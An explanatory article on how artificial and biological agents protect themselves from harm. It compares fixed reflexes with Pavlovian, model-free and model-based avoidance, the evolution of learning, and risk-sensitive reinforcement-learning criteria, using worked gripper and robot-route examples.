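# How artificial agents learn to protect themselves, compared with hard-coded reflexes

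## Reflexes, conditioned responses and learned avoidance

In robotics and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Animals, people, robots, simulated creatures and some computer programs are all agents, and most of them can be harmed. Evolution or an engineer can give an agent a fixed protective response to a harmful stimulus, or the agent can learn from experience what leads to harm and act before it happens.

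A person who touches a hot plate can show both a reflex and learned avoidance. The hand jerks back before the person has decided anything. This is a reflex, a fast response that fixed wiring (or, in a machine, fixed code) ties to a stimulus, and that runs regardless of its consequences. The next day, the person sees the plate's warning lamp and keeps clear, which is learned avoidance. A robot gripper with a temperature sensor and one line of code can reproduce the reflex, but it will keep touching the plate day after day because nothing in it has changed.

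### Nociception, pain and punishment

Nociception occurs when sensors detect actual or imminent damage, whether or not anyone feels anything. In 2020, the International Association for the Study of Pain defined pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" of the kind that goes with tissue damage or the threat of it, and added that activity in sensory neurons is not enough to infer pain. The review *Pain Perception and Modulation* explains that pain and nociception can each occur without the other. People with phantom limb pain hurt in a limb that no longer exists, and nociception often makes people adjust their posture without being aware of it.

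A punishment signal is a number, usually negative, that a learning rule receives after a bad outcome. Suppose the gripper's sensor reads 80 °C. That reading is nociception. The gripper's code can send it straight to the motor to produce a reflex, convert it into a punishment of −10 for a learning rule, or pass it to the controller as information about the current situation. The gripper doesn't have to feel anything to detect the heat or to use the reading in any of these ways.

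In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) object that robotics has mostly kept nociception and punishment separate. Engineers use nociception to trigger preprogrammed movements, and they use punishment as an arbitrary number, with little relation to the robot's body, that keeps the robot out of certain states. They also cite evidence that brains process punishment and reward through partly different pathways, a difference that is ignored when punishment is treated as negative reward. Pain theorists have nonetheless found the idea of a punishment signal useful. In the model in *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025), the motivational side of pain is a punishment signal that the brain uses to work out which earlier events and actions led to the injury.

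### From fixed reflex to warning cue

A fixed reflex needs to store only a threshold and a movement, and experience changes neither. The movement can still be elaborate. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues describe a withdrawal reflex that Kuehn and Haddadin gave a robot. It classifies mechanical contact as none, light, moderate or severe, and scales the retreat and the stiffness of the joints to match. The response is still preprogrammed, and it cannot begin until something has touched the robot.

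The human withdrawal reflex is also hard to change. In *The nociceptive withdrawal reflex does not adapt to joint position change* (2013), Eckert, Riley and colleagues gave ten adults strong electric shocks to the index finger with the arm in five different positions. Muscle responses had the same timing and size in all five, and the arm pulled in the same general direction, although its exact direction and force varied somewhat. The participants then practised a fast voluntary push or pull for 200 trials, but the reflex hardly changed. In one shoulder muscle, its onset went from 78 to 84 milliseconds after the shock. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a small effect. Still, a reflex like this would presumably pull the hand away from a hot plate even if a second one stood behind it.

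The next grade is a reflex whose strength changes with use. It may weaken when a harmless stimulus repeats (habituation) or strengthen when a painful one does (wind-up). In addition to a threshold and a movement, the agent stores a sensitivity that experience raises or lowers. A gripper with this reflex would jerk harder after repeated burns, but it would still have to touch the plate before reacting, because it stores no link between the lamp and the heat.

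A Pavlovian response adds that connection. If the lamp regularly lights before the burn, the lamp alone starts to trigger withdrawal or freezing. Experience changes which stimuli the agent takes as predicting harm, but the response itself comes from an inborn set. *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* reviews evidence against early learning theorists' expectation that punishment makes any action rarer. Rats can learn only a small set of responses to avoid punishment, and in some experiments repeated shocks made them freeze more. If consequences governed freezing, shocks that followed it should have made it rarer. A Pavlovian response has the great advantage of coming early, but it can be the wrong response, as when an animal freezes with its paw already on the plate and gets burnt.

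### Learning from consequences

To do better, the agent has to learn about its own actions. Reinforcement learning is the standard mathematics for this, and Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, give the usual formulation. At each step the agent is in a state (gripper above the plate, lamp lit), takes an action (reach or withdraw), and receives a reward, which is negative if the outcome is bad. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Value is the total future reward, less punishment, that it expects from a state or an action, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

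$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The agent does not know these totals in advance. It starts with guesses and corrects them by the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what it expected:

$$\delta = \text{reward} + \gamma \times \text{next value} - \text{current value}$$

It then adds a fraction of $\delta$ to the current value; this fraction is called the learning rate. In Q-learning, a common version of the method, the current value is that of the action just taken, and the next value is that of the best action available afterwards. Neuroscientists have long linked $\delta$ to brief bursts of dopamine in the midbrain, which is one reason the same theory is used for both animals and robots.

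In the gripper example, the discount is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and every value starts at 0. Touching the plate triggers a reflex that pulls the gripper away, and the learning rule receives a reward of −10. Every other step gives a reward of 0. Suppose the gripper happens to reach on its first two trials.

| Trial | Step | Prediction error | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reach while the lamp is lit | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
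| 1 | Touch the plate | −10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −10 | −5 |
| 2 | Reach while the lamp is lit | 0 + 0.9 × (−5) − 0 = −4.5 | −2.25 |
| 2 | Touch the plate | −10 + 0.9 × 0 − (−5) = −5 | −7.5 |

From the first burn, the gripper learns that contact is bad but learns nothing about reaching. On the second trial, it uses the negative value of contact to lower the value of the reach that led to it. By the third trial, reaching has a value of −2.25 and withdrawing has a value of 0, so a gripper that picks the higher-valued action withdraws at the lamp and avoids being burned.

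This is model-free avoidance: the agent stores values for actions and has no representation of why they are good or bad. Learning takes two burns in this tiny world, and would take more if there were more steps between the action and the harm. Once the gripper withdraws every time, it receives the 0 it expects, so there is no prediction error to learn from. If someone disconnects the plate but leaves the lamp working, the value for reaching stays at −2.25. Many learning agents therefore choose with some randomness. Under the softmax rule that Mahajan and Seymour give, with its temperature (a setting for how much the agent explores) at 1, the gripper would still reach on about one trial in ten. It would then discover if the plate was cold, but would keep burning itself if the plate was still hot.

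Model-based control instead stores which state follows from each action and the reward for each outcome. After a single burn, the gripper has stored that reaching leads to contact and that contact has a reward of −10, so it can compute the value of reaching as 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9 and withdraw on the second trial. If it is told that the plate is disconnected, it replaces −10 with 0 and reaches again at once, without first having to touch the plate to learn that it is safe. Mahajan and Seymour say that this kind of control needs less experience and adapts more flexibly. But the computation takes time, which an agent already touching the plate does not have, and an inaccurate model can produce a bad plan. Psychologists draw a parallel distinction between habitual and goal-directed behaviour. On the usual account, the two systems compete within one brain, and the more reliable or less uncertain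 one takes control.

### Telling the grades apart from outside

Very different mechanisms can produce the same movement, and an observer sees only the movement. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* (Oleson and Cheer, 2013) describes an example from the American psychologist John B. Watson, who placed a person's hand on electrodes and rang a bell two seconds before a mild shock. At first the finger lifted at the shock, but within a few trials it lifted at the bell. Watson took this for a conditioned reflex, a Pavlovian response. Later researchers classed it as avoidance (an action that prevents harm, whereas escape ends harm already under way), because lifting the finger broke the circuit and prevented the shock. Both interpretations fit because lifting the finger was both the reflex response to a shock and a way to prevent one.

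A shift in response to a warning cue therefore rules out a plain reflex but settles little else. Reversing the cue's meaning is a more demanding test. If a red lamp first means hot and a green one cold, and the meanings are then swapped, an inborn aversion to red would persist. A Pavlovian or model-free learner would adjust after enough new trials, while a model-based learner could adjust as soon as it learned of the swap.

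Researchers can distinguish inborn movements from purposeful actions by blocking the usual response or requiring a different one. The psychologist B. F. Skinner distinguished behaviour that a stimulus elicits from behaviour that the animal emits, and emitted behaviour should be trainable in many forms. The spinal cord mostly lacks this flexibility. According to *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, it can learn, but an experimenter cannot freely choose whether to use the same outcome to train a leg to bend or to straighten. Whole animals are more flexible. Oleson and Cheer saw rats, early in training, break the circuit of an electrified floor by balancing their hind paws on one bar and propping their front paws against the wall, a solution nobody had planned for. They also describe an early study in which Warner's animals scrambled under a hurdle to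 escape a shock but jumped over it to avoid one, so the avoidance response was not just the escape response made earlier.

A stricter version requires the animal to make the opposite movement to get the same result, or to withhold the old response because it now prevents that result. Few experiments include such checks. *The role of the anterior, mediodorsal, and parafascicular thalamus in instrumental conditioning* makes this criticism of a well-known set of studies in which rabbits turned a wheel to avoid shock. Wheel-turning has passed the withholding test in other studies, but nobody seems to have checked whether a rabbit would turn the wheel the other way.

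Devaluation tests whether an agent is acting from stored values or from a model. The experimenter trains an action, makes its outcome worthless or harmless, and checks whether the action stops before the agent can learn from new outcomes. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, trained 74 students to press a left or right foot pedal to prevent a shock to the left or right wrist. They then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students so, and ran nine more trials without shocks. Responses to the cue for the disconnected wrist fell by 74%, and responses to the cue for the wrist that was still connected fell by 2%. By the usual standard, this is model-based avoidance, though the experimenters had supplied much of the model by telling the students what each pedal did.

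The evidence from rats is more mixed. After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food that has lost its appeal, but after long training they keep pressing. Adams first reported this result, and many later studies have replicated it, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to find the same effect of long training in people and did not find it. *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance* reports a test of avoidance in rats that raised the value of an outcome instead of lowering it. The experimenters used morphine to raise the value of a safety signal, but the rats worked no harder to avoid shock until the signal itself came back, which looks like habit.

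The table gives the result to expect from each grade in its pure form.

| Grade of protection | Moves to a warning cue | Reverses when the cues swap | Takes a new form when blocked | Stops after devaluation, before new experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reflex | No | No | No | No |
| Reflex of changing strength | No | No | No | No |
| Pavlovian response | Yes | Yes, after new pairings | Only within the inborn stock | Sometimes |
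| Model-free avoidance | Yes | Yes, after new trials | Yes, after new trials | No |
| Model-based avoidance | Yes | Yes, on learning of the swap | Yes, if the model covers another route | Yes |

A cue may call to mind the particular harm it predicts, and the inborn response to the cue can then fade when that harm becomes less bad. A response that fades after devaluation therefore does not by itself prove that an agent chooses its actions by their results. A failure of the test is also hard to interpret, because an agent that keeps responding after devaluation may have a strong habit or only a weak grasp of its goals, as de Wit and colleagues point out.

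### Essential but not enough

Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues hold that reflexes are essential to any autonomous agent but "not enough to cope with a highly dynamic environment". They argue that no designer can specify in advance when a body will change with age or injury, when an animal will need a new gait to spare a damaged leg, or when it must accept pain to escape something that would kill it. These reasons are plausible, but they are part of the motivation for the work. The experiment compares learning networks with one another, so it does not test the claim.

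1. Taking the reflex away from an agent that learns makes it markedly worse off. In the worked example a reflex ended both burns; without it the first touch might have destroyed the gripper. "Any autonomous agent" is a very strong phrase, however, and one agent that does well without reflexes would refute it. A narrower version is easier to defend: reflexes are essential where harm develops faster than the agent can compute, or where it cannot afford the first mistake.

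2. An agent with reflexes alone fails even when its reflexes are good ones. Fixed code can anticipate. Ruiz-del-Solar and colleagues built a fall-management system, which Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues describe, that monitors a humanoid robot's stability in real time and launches protective movements of the whole body. Its weakness is that the designers tuned it for robot soccer, so it suits only even floors. Beating a cruder reflex than this would prove little.

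3. The failure comes from change in the environment or the body, and the researchers say beforehand how much change counts. Otherwise "highly dynamic" can absorb any result, because wherever reflexes turn out to suffice, one can reply that the world was not dynamic enough.

4. The advantage comes from learning. The agents under comparison need the same body and the same sensors, the better one's behaviour has to pass the tests above, and the harm it suffers while it learns has to count against it.

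## When a fixed response is enough and when learning pays

Anyone testing whether reflexes fail in a changing environment first has to specify the kind of change, because some kinds favour learning and others make it useless. *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2016) describes it as a paradox that change can select both for and against learning.

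### Change between lives and change within a life

In a world that never changes, evolution can build in the right response, and an animal that had to learn it would only repeat its ancestors' mistakes. When the past and present carry no information about the future, there is nothing to learn, as *On the Evolution of Learning* points out, and the learner is worse off if computation uses any resources. Learning can be better than a fixed response only between these extremes, and the amount of change alone does not determine where.

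The biologist David Stephens concluded in *Change, regularity, and value in the evolution of animal learning* (1991) that learning helps with events that change between generations but stay regular within one. An inborn response reflects the experience of an animal's ancestors, and learning adds information from the animal's own life. Learning is worthwhile only if the ancestors' experience leaves the right response in doubt and the animal's early experience helps to settle it.

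Suppose a factory ships the gripper from the earlier example to many workshops. If a red lamp means a hot plate in every workshop, the factory can hard-code that rule. If half the workshops use red for hot and half use green, but each keeps the same colours for years, the gripper has to learn which colour means hot in its own workshop. If the colours change meaning at random from minute to minute, the gripper can't learn anything about the lamp from earlier burns, and it does best to ignore the colours and keep away from the plate.

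A small calculation makes the condition exact. Suppose there are two possible responses, and the usual one is right in a fraction $f$ of lives (the fixity of the best action). An animal's own experience points to the right response with probability $r$ (the reliability of experience). Both are above one half, and both kinds of mistake cost the same. If experience points to the unusual response, the odds that the unusual response really is right are

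$$(1-f)\,r \; : \; f\,(1-r)$$

These odds favour the unusual response exactly when $r > f$. In a lineage where $f = 0.9$ and $r = 0.8$, they are 0.08 to 0.18, so the animal should stick to its inborn preference. In a lineage where $f = 0.6$ and $r$ is still 0.8, they are 0.32 to 0.12, so the animal should go by experience.

### The test with fruit flies

Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested this question in living animals. Experiments of this kind often use a female fruit fly's choice of where to lay her eggs, for example on an orange or a pineapple medium. By choosing which eggs will found the next generation, experimenters can control how consistently the best choice stays the same across generations (fixity) and how well a fly's own experience predicts it (reliability). *Change and reliability in the evolution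 of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), the dissertation behind the paper, reports that after 30 generations, learning had evolved under some conditions and non-learning under others. The interaction of fixity and reliability determined which evolved, so the result could not have been predicted from the amount of change across generations alone.

Another experiment in the dissertation ran for 40 generations and varied the reliability of smells and colours in every combination. Flies from environments with reliable smells learned better about smells than about colours, and flies from environments with reliable colours did the reverse. Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, call this inborn readiness to learn some things more easily than others "prepared learning". Evolution can apparently fix which cues an animal learns about, while the animal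 learns from experience what those cues mean. An engineer could do the same for the gripper by wiring it to attend to lamps and letting it learn what the colours mean.

These experiments are good evidence because the experimenters set the pattern of change themselves, whereas researchers comparing species usually have to guess at it. But the experiments cover a narrow range. The flies could already learn when selection began, so the results concern how an existing ability changes, and choosing where to lay eggs is very different from escaping injury. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, call the literature of direct tests "still small" and warn that the meaning of "change" differs between models. According to the laboratory's web page, Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, the laboratory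 lost its evolved populations during the pandemic shutdown, so no one can study those flies again.

### What mistakes and machinery cost

The condition $r > f$ leaves out the price of learning. The following numbers are invented to show how it enters.

Suppose an agent meets a danger 100 times in its life, and each wrong response adds 1 to its penalty. A fixed response is right for the whole life with probability $p$ and wrong for the whole life otherwise, so its average penalty is $100(1-p)$. A learner makes 5 errors before it gets the response right, and its learning machinery adds 2, for a total penalty of 7. The fixed response is therefore better on average when $p$ is above 0.93, and learning is better when $p is below it. At $p = 0.95$ the fixed response has an average penalty of 5, and at $p = 0.8$ it has an average penalty of 20.

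The averages hide a difference in risk. At $p = 0.95$ the fixed response costs nothing in 95 lives out of 100 and costs 100 in each of the other five, while the learner pays 7 every time. If an animal can survive 30 wrong responses but not 100, a simple average will flatter the fixed response. (A harm that kills at the first mistake is another matter, since the learner would not survive to use the lesson.)

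In a variant of this example, the danger changes during the agent's life. The fixed response suits each new period with probability 0.8, and the learner starts from scratch after every change.

| Encounters before the danger changes | Learner's errors in a life | Learner's total cost | Average cost of the fixed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no change within a life) | 5 | 7 | 20 |
| 50 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
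| 25 | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 | 102 | 20 |

When the danger changes every 5 encounters, it changes just as the learner finishes learning, so every response the learner makes is wrong. A better learner would detect that its recent experience doesn't predict the danger and would settle on the response that is right most often, which is the fixed response. It would then make the same 20 errors on average as the fixed agent, with an added penalty of 2 for learning machinery it didn't need.

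The charge of 2 has counterparts in nature. Cabbage white butterflies that learn better have fewer eggs, for instance, and any young learner gives up some feeding time to learn. The size of these losses relative to the harm from an injury will differ between animals, and the example does not establish it.

### Agents that learn not to learn

Evolution is too slow for anyone to map the whole boundary between learning and not learning in flies. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) maps it in artificial neural networks using meta-learning, a method in which training shapes how an agent will learn. An outer training loop adjusts a network's connection weights over many simulated lives, much as evolution adjusts genes. The weights stay fixed within each life, but the network can still learn because it receives its last action and reward as input and keeps a memory of them in its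 activity. Training can also produce a network that ignores this information and always does the same thing.

In Lange and Sprekeler's simplest task, a life consists of $T$ choices between two options. The safe option always gives a reward of 0. The risky option has an average reward $\mu$ that stays the same throughout a life but differs between lives. $\mu$ comes from a bell curve with mean −1 and spread $\sigma_p$, so the risky option is usually worse than the safe one, and lives differ more when $\sigma_p$ is larger. Individual rewards from the risky option scatter around $\mu$ with spread $\sigma_l$. The more they scatter, the more tries it takes to find out whether the option is good, and Lange and Sprekeler use $\sigma_l$ to measure how hard the task is to learn.

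An agent that tries the risky option $n$ times and then sticks with whichever option looks better can expect a total of

$$-n + \mathbb{E}\left[(T-n)\,\mu\,p(\hat{\mu}>0)\right]$$

The first term is the expected loss from exploring, which averages 1 per try. The second is what the agent gains over the rest of its life if its estimate $\hat{\mu}$ is positive and it switches to the risky option.

The simplest case has no scatter, so one try of the risky option reveals $\mu$ exactly. With $\sigma_p = 1$ the risky option is good in about 16% of lives, and knowing $\mu$ is worth about 0.083 for each remaining choice. In a life of 100 choices that comes to 8.2, well above the average loss of 1 from the try. In a life of 10 choices it comes to only 0.75, so the agent should never try the risky option. With $\sigma_p = 0.5$ the risky option is good in only about 2% of lives, and a life would need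 more than 230 choices for the gain to exceed the loss. Scatter makes learning less worthwhile because the agent needs more tries and has fewer choices left in which to use what it learns.

Lange and Sprekeler calculated the best number of tries across a grid of values for $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$, then trained networks on the same grid. Both methods showed a region where agents explore and learn and a region where they always take the safe option, with a sharp boundary between them. Longer lives made learning worthwhile in harder tasks, so the learning region grew. Networks in the non-learning region took the safe option even in lives where the risky one was better.

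When learning was only slightly better than a fixed response, chance strongly affected which strategy emerged. The researchers trained 1,000 networks on such a task from different random starting points. Some never tried the risky option, while others explored and learned. A robot or an animal that does not learn about some danger may therefore be one for which learning would have been better, but selection or training settled on the fixed response first.

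Lange and Sprekeler also used a six-by-six maze where a small reward always lies in the same place. A medium reward lies in one of 5 places and a large one in one of 11, and both places stay the same for a whole life. Agents that had trained on short lives repeatedly walked straight to the small reward. With longer lives they first searched for the medium reward, and eventually for the large one. They also went back to the small reward when too little time remained to reach a better one. However, agents did worse when their lives were longer or shorter than the ones they had trained on.

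The experiments support hard-coding a response when it suits nearly every life, as Stephens's argument already implied. They also support it when the right response varies a lot and learning it would help greatly, but would take too much of the agent's life. The researchers apply this to robots that train in simulation and then adapt to a real body. Engineers want that adaptation to be quick, to avoid physical damage, but training for a short horizon also pushes the robot towards not learning, or towards exploring too little to find the best policy.

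Neither task can injure the agent, and a bad choice only lowers its score. Conditions also stay constant during each agent's lifetime. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that if conditions kept changing, how long they lasted would matter in the way that lifetime does in their results. The table above shows this pattern, but their experiments do not test it.

### How learning can guide inborn responses

Learning can also affect which inborn responses evolve. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that animals may first learn a useful behaviour and that their descendants may later be born with it. Houghton (2024) explains in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to an incomplete set of genes that would otherwise be useless, and that ordinary selection can then complete the set without any animal passing on what it has learned.

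In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated an extreme case. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections. Only one of the $2^{20}$ patterns of connections, a little over a million, brings any benefit. Even a near miss brings none, so evolution without learning has no gradient to follow. Each of 20 genes switches a connection on, switches it off, or leaves it to learning. The organism tries random settings for the open connections and keeps the good pattern if it finds it.

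An organism whose inborn settings are all correct but which leaves ten connections open has one chance in 1,024 of finding the pattern on each try. With five open connections, it has one chance in 32. Each additional correct gene therefore improves the odds, so selection can build up the pattern step by step. In the simulation, populations of learners found the pattern after producing far fewer than a million organisms, while populations that could not learn never found it.

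The good pattern in this simulation never changes. By Stephens's argument, a fixed response should do best in such a world, and learning is useful only because evolution would otherwise fail to find that response. The last few genes evolve slowly, however, because an organism with two open connections needs only about four tries to find the pattern. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms lose only time on a failed try. If each failure meant a burn, selection would presumably favor the complete inborn response more strongly.

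Hinton and Nowlan also note that the organism has to recognise success, and that this ability must come before the Baldwin effect. For self-protection, that means an inborn signal that distinguishes harm from safety. This supports building in nociception and some form of punishment signal, but it does not show that the agent needs a reflex.

How often this happens in nature is uncertain. Hinton and Nowlan say the effect matters only where evolution would have trouble finding the solution alone, and they could not say how common such problems are. In *Sinking In*, Heyes, Chater and Dwyer judge the effect plausible in models but find "little direct empirical evidence" that it occurs. They also argue that people and animals learn some fears easily because evolution has changed what they attend to, not how they learn. In fruit flies, learning has sped up genetic change under some conditions and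 slowed it under others. A likely reason for the slowing is that an animal that learns to compensate for a poor inborn response can survive to pass it on. A population that both evolves and learns can still die out, as one simulated population did in Ackley and Littman (1991) after a period of success.

### Speed and the cost of computing

A reflex can help even an agent that has already learned everything useful, because reflexes are fast. The withdrawal reflex that Eckert and colleagues measured began about 80 milliseconds after the shock. A gripper moving at half a metre per second travels 4 centimetres in that time, and 25 centimetres if its controller takes half a second to plan.

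A fast response needs a short path from sensor to motor, and both evolution and learning can produce one. Once an agent has stored a value for each action, it can look up the best one quickly. It can also respond to a warning before the harm arrives, which is sooner than any reflex triggered by the harm itself. Speed favors an inborn reflex mainly where the harm comes without warning or the agent has not yet had time to learn.

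Computing also uses energy and hardware, even when there is plenty of time. In the worked example, raising the penalty for the learning machinery from 2 to 15 would bring the learner's total to 20 and eliminate its advantage at $p = 0.8$. Lange and Sprekeler's networks were the same size whether or not they learned, and computation carried no penalty, so a short life or a predictable world was enough to produce their hard-coded behaviour. In a real animal or robot, the energy and hardware needed for computing would widen the range of conditions in which a fixed response does better.

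### Fixed rules that take context into account

The example so far is a little unfair to fixed responses because it allows them only one answer for a whole life. A fixed rule can take context as input and give a different answer in each situation. If every workshop has a sign on the wall that explains its lamp colours, the factory can program the gripper to read the sign, so it never needs to learn from a burn. In the example, a better rule of this kind means a higher $p$. The learner does clearly better than the fixed rule when $p$ is 0.8, but worse when $p$ is 0.95.

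Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) show roughly how well such rules can do in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*. They evolved self-copying computer programs that had to follow a winding trail of nutrients. A program scored a point for each new nutrient location and lost one for each step onto empty ground. Two numbers on the trail marked left and right turns. The computer chose new numbers for each life, so 37 might mean left for one program and right for another, but their meanings stayed the same within a life. Stephens expected learning to be advantageous under this pattern of change.

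Many populations evolved a fixed rule that the researchers call error recovery. At any turn marker, the program turns to its default side. If it lands on empty ground, it steps back and turns the other way. It keeps no memory of the mistake, so it repeats it at the next marker of the same kind, yet it typically reaches 78–84% of the maximum score. Other populations evolved imprinting, in which the program learns early in life what the markers mean and keeps that association permanently. Imprinting reaches 97–99% of the maximum score.

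Learning therefore gave the better score, but evolution usually produced error recovery instead. In the three environments where any population finished the trail, 54 of 150 populations did. Of these, 42 used error recovery, 11 used imprinting, and one used a hybrid of two fixed strategies. Pontes and colleagues attribute the rarity of learning to the flexible fixed strategies already working so well that learning offered too little extra advantage. Error recovery also coped with every trail layout the researchers tried, whereas most imprinting programs got lost on trails that began differently from those on which they had evolved.

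Swapping the markers' meanings late in the trail lowered imprinting's score to 87–92%, while error recovery's score did not change. Programs that could learn the new meanings scored 95–97%, but only 18 of 900 populations evolved any ability to relearn after a swap. In 10 of those 18, the programs could relearn however often the markers changed.

Marker 37 means left in one life and right in another, but looks the same in both. If nothing else in view distinguishes the two lives, no fixed rule that depends only on the present, however complicated, can reliably choose the correct turn. Error recovery lets the agent make the mistake and then correct it. This is fine when a wrong step loses one point, but a poor approach when the mistake itself causes injury, as touching a hot plate does.

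It seems better to call a response fixed if it would be the same in the same present situation, whatever the agent had been through before. If the rule could take the agent's whole past as input, every response would count as fixed, including learned ones. Lange and Sprekeler's learning networks, for example, have fixed weights throughout life, but they learn because their response depends on what has happened to them. In *Adaptive Behavior and Learning*, Staddon makes a similar distinction. He argues that simple mechanisms with little dependence on history can do a surprising amount, and that every animal still needs some of them, but that behaviour has to depend more on the animal's past as its surroundings become more complex.

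The evolved programs also give some support to the other half of that view. In a fourth environment, where the first two turns were unpredictable from the start, none of the 50 populations evolved learning or error recovery, and none got past the first turn. Pontes and colleagues conclude that reflexive steps, such as retreating from empty ground, had to evolve before learning could be built from them. The two populations whose imprinting worked on any trail still used those steps. On its first wrong turn, a program used error recovery to step back, tried the other side, and only then stored what the marker meant.

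## Learning when a mistake can be fatal

Trial and error works only if the agent survives its errors. If each error kills with probability $q$, independently of the others, an agent that needs $n$ errors to learn survives them with probability

$$(1-q)^n$$

If each error carries a 20% risk of death ($q = 0.2$) and an agent needs five errors to learn ($n = 5$), its chance of surviving is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. For 95% of such agents to survive, the risk per error would have to be about 1%. Faster learning improves survival only to a limited extent. The model-free gripper learned to withdraw after two burns and the model-based gripper after one, so with a 20% risk of death per burn, they would survive 64% and 80% of the time, respectively.

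A fixed response compares much better with learning when a mistake can be fatal. In the earlier example of 100 encounters with a danger, it had to be right in 93% of lives to beat a learner that made five errors. If each wrong response kills with probability 0.2, the learner has about a 33% chance of surviving its five errors. An agent whose fixed response is wrong will almost certainly die, and one whose fixed response is right will live, so fixed agents survive more often than learners if their response is right in more than 33% of lives. With two possible responses, an agent that picked one at random at birth and never changed it would have about a 50% chance of surviving, which is still better than the learner's.

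Mahajan and Seymour sort the remedies using García and Fernández's classification. An engineer can change the agent's objective to give more weight to bad outcomes, or change how the agent explores so that it encounters fewer of them.

### Changing what the agent optimises

Suppose a robot can take a short route or a long one. The short route gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.95, but the robot falls the rest of the time and gets −50. The long route always gives 6. The short route's mean reward is 7, so an ordinary reinforcement learner prefers it.

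Under a worst-case criterion, the robot compares −50 with 6 and takes the long route. It would do the same even if it fell only once in a million trips on the shorter route, which is too cautious for most purposes.

Pessimistic Q-learning is a compromise. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent will act well later. The pessimistic version mixes in the worst action, with a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

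$$V_\beta(s') = (1-\beta)\max_a Q(s',a) + \beta \min_a Q(s',a)$$

This pessimism is about the agent's own future actions, so now suppose that a careful step on the short route gives a reward of 10 and a careless one gives −50. Without discounting, the route is worth $10 - 60\beta$, which drops below 6 once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.067. Zorowitz and colleagues, whose work Mahajan and Seymour review, used this rule to model anxiety. An agent that expects to fail at avoiding harm later comes to fear situations still far from the threat.

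The robot's model of the world may instead be uncertain. Robust methods plan for the worst of a set of plausible models. If the chance of a fall could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, the robot plans for 10%, which makes the short route worth 4.

Another approach subtracts a penalty for risk from the mean. If risk is measured by variance, the short route scores $7 - 171\lambda$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, and it scores lower than the long route if $\lambda$ is above about 0.006. But variance also counts unexpectedly good outcomes as risk. A third route that gives a reward of 6 with probability 0.95 and 66 otherwise has the same variance as the short route and is never worse than the long route, yet a robot with $\lambda = 0.02$ would choose the long route over it. A learner can also become risk-averse by using a higher learning rate for negative prediction errors than for positive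 ones. If the rate is twice as high, the learner's estimate of the short route's value settles at around 4.3.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids the problem with good surprises by averaging only the worst outcomes. Mahajan and Seymour define it as the mean return, given that the return is at or below a chosen quantile $\zeta$. With only two possible outcomes, the tail has to be cut by probability instead. The worst 10% of the short route's outcomes consist of the 5% that are falls and another 5% that are ordinary trips, so the average is

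$$\frac{0.05 \times (-50) + 0.05 \times 10}{0.10} = -20$$

For any $\zeta$ of at least 0.05, the result is $10 - 3/\zeta$, so a robot that averages less than the worst 75% of outcomes takes the long route. When an agent makes several choices in a row, it can commit to one level of risk at the start or apply the same $\zeta$ again at each step. These two methods can lead to different actions.

All these criteria put harm and reward on one scale. A constrained method keeps them apart:

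$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{total cost}] \le b$$

Suppose a fall earns no reward and counts as 1 toward the budget $b$, which is 0.02 falls per trip. The best policy is to take the short route on a random 40% of trips, which earns an average reward of 7.4. This policy meets the budget exactly, yet the agent still falls on average once every 50 trips. A constraint on an average rules out the harm only if $b$ is zero.

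| Criterion | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 6 | Short |
| Worst case | −50 | 6 | Long |
| Pessimistic, $\beta = 0.1$ (falls are missteps) | 4 | 6 | Long |
| Robust, up to 10% falls | 4 | 6 | Long |
| Mean less variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.02$ | 3.6 | 6 | Long |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −20 | 6 | Long |
| Constraint, 0.02 falls per trip | 9.5 reward, 0.05 cost | 6 reward, 0 cost | Short on 40% of trips |

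If a fall is fatal, −50 is an arbitrary number. Mahajan and Seymour suggest that major damage might belong in the agent's model of the world and its body, because the harm lies in losing access to future rewards. Suppose a fatal fall gives no reward and prevents all later trips. Over $T$ planned trips, a robot can then expect a total reward of $190(1-0.95^T)$ if it always takes the short route and $6T$ if it always takes the long one. The short route is better for up to 20 trips, and the long route is better for more. A long-lived robot that simply maximises its mean total reward will therefore be careful if it knows the risk.

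That proviso is the weak point of the approach. After 13 trips on the short route, about half of the robots would never have fallen. They would have seen only 10s, so if they judged by their own experience alone, every criterion in the table would favor staying on the short route. Changing the criterion helps an agent that already has some idea of how bad the outcomes can be.

### Changing how the agent explores

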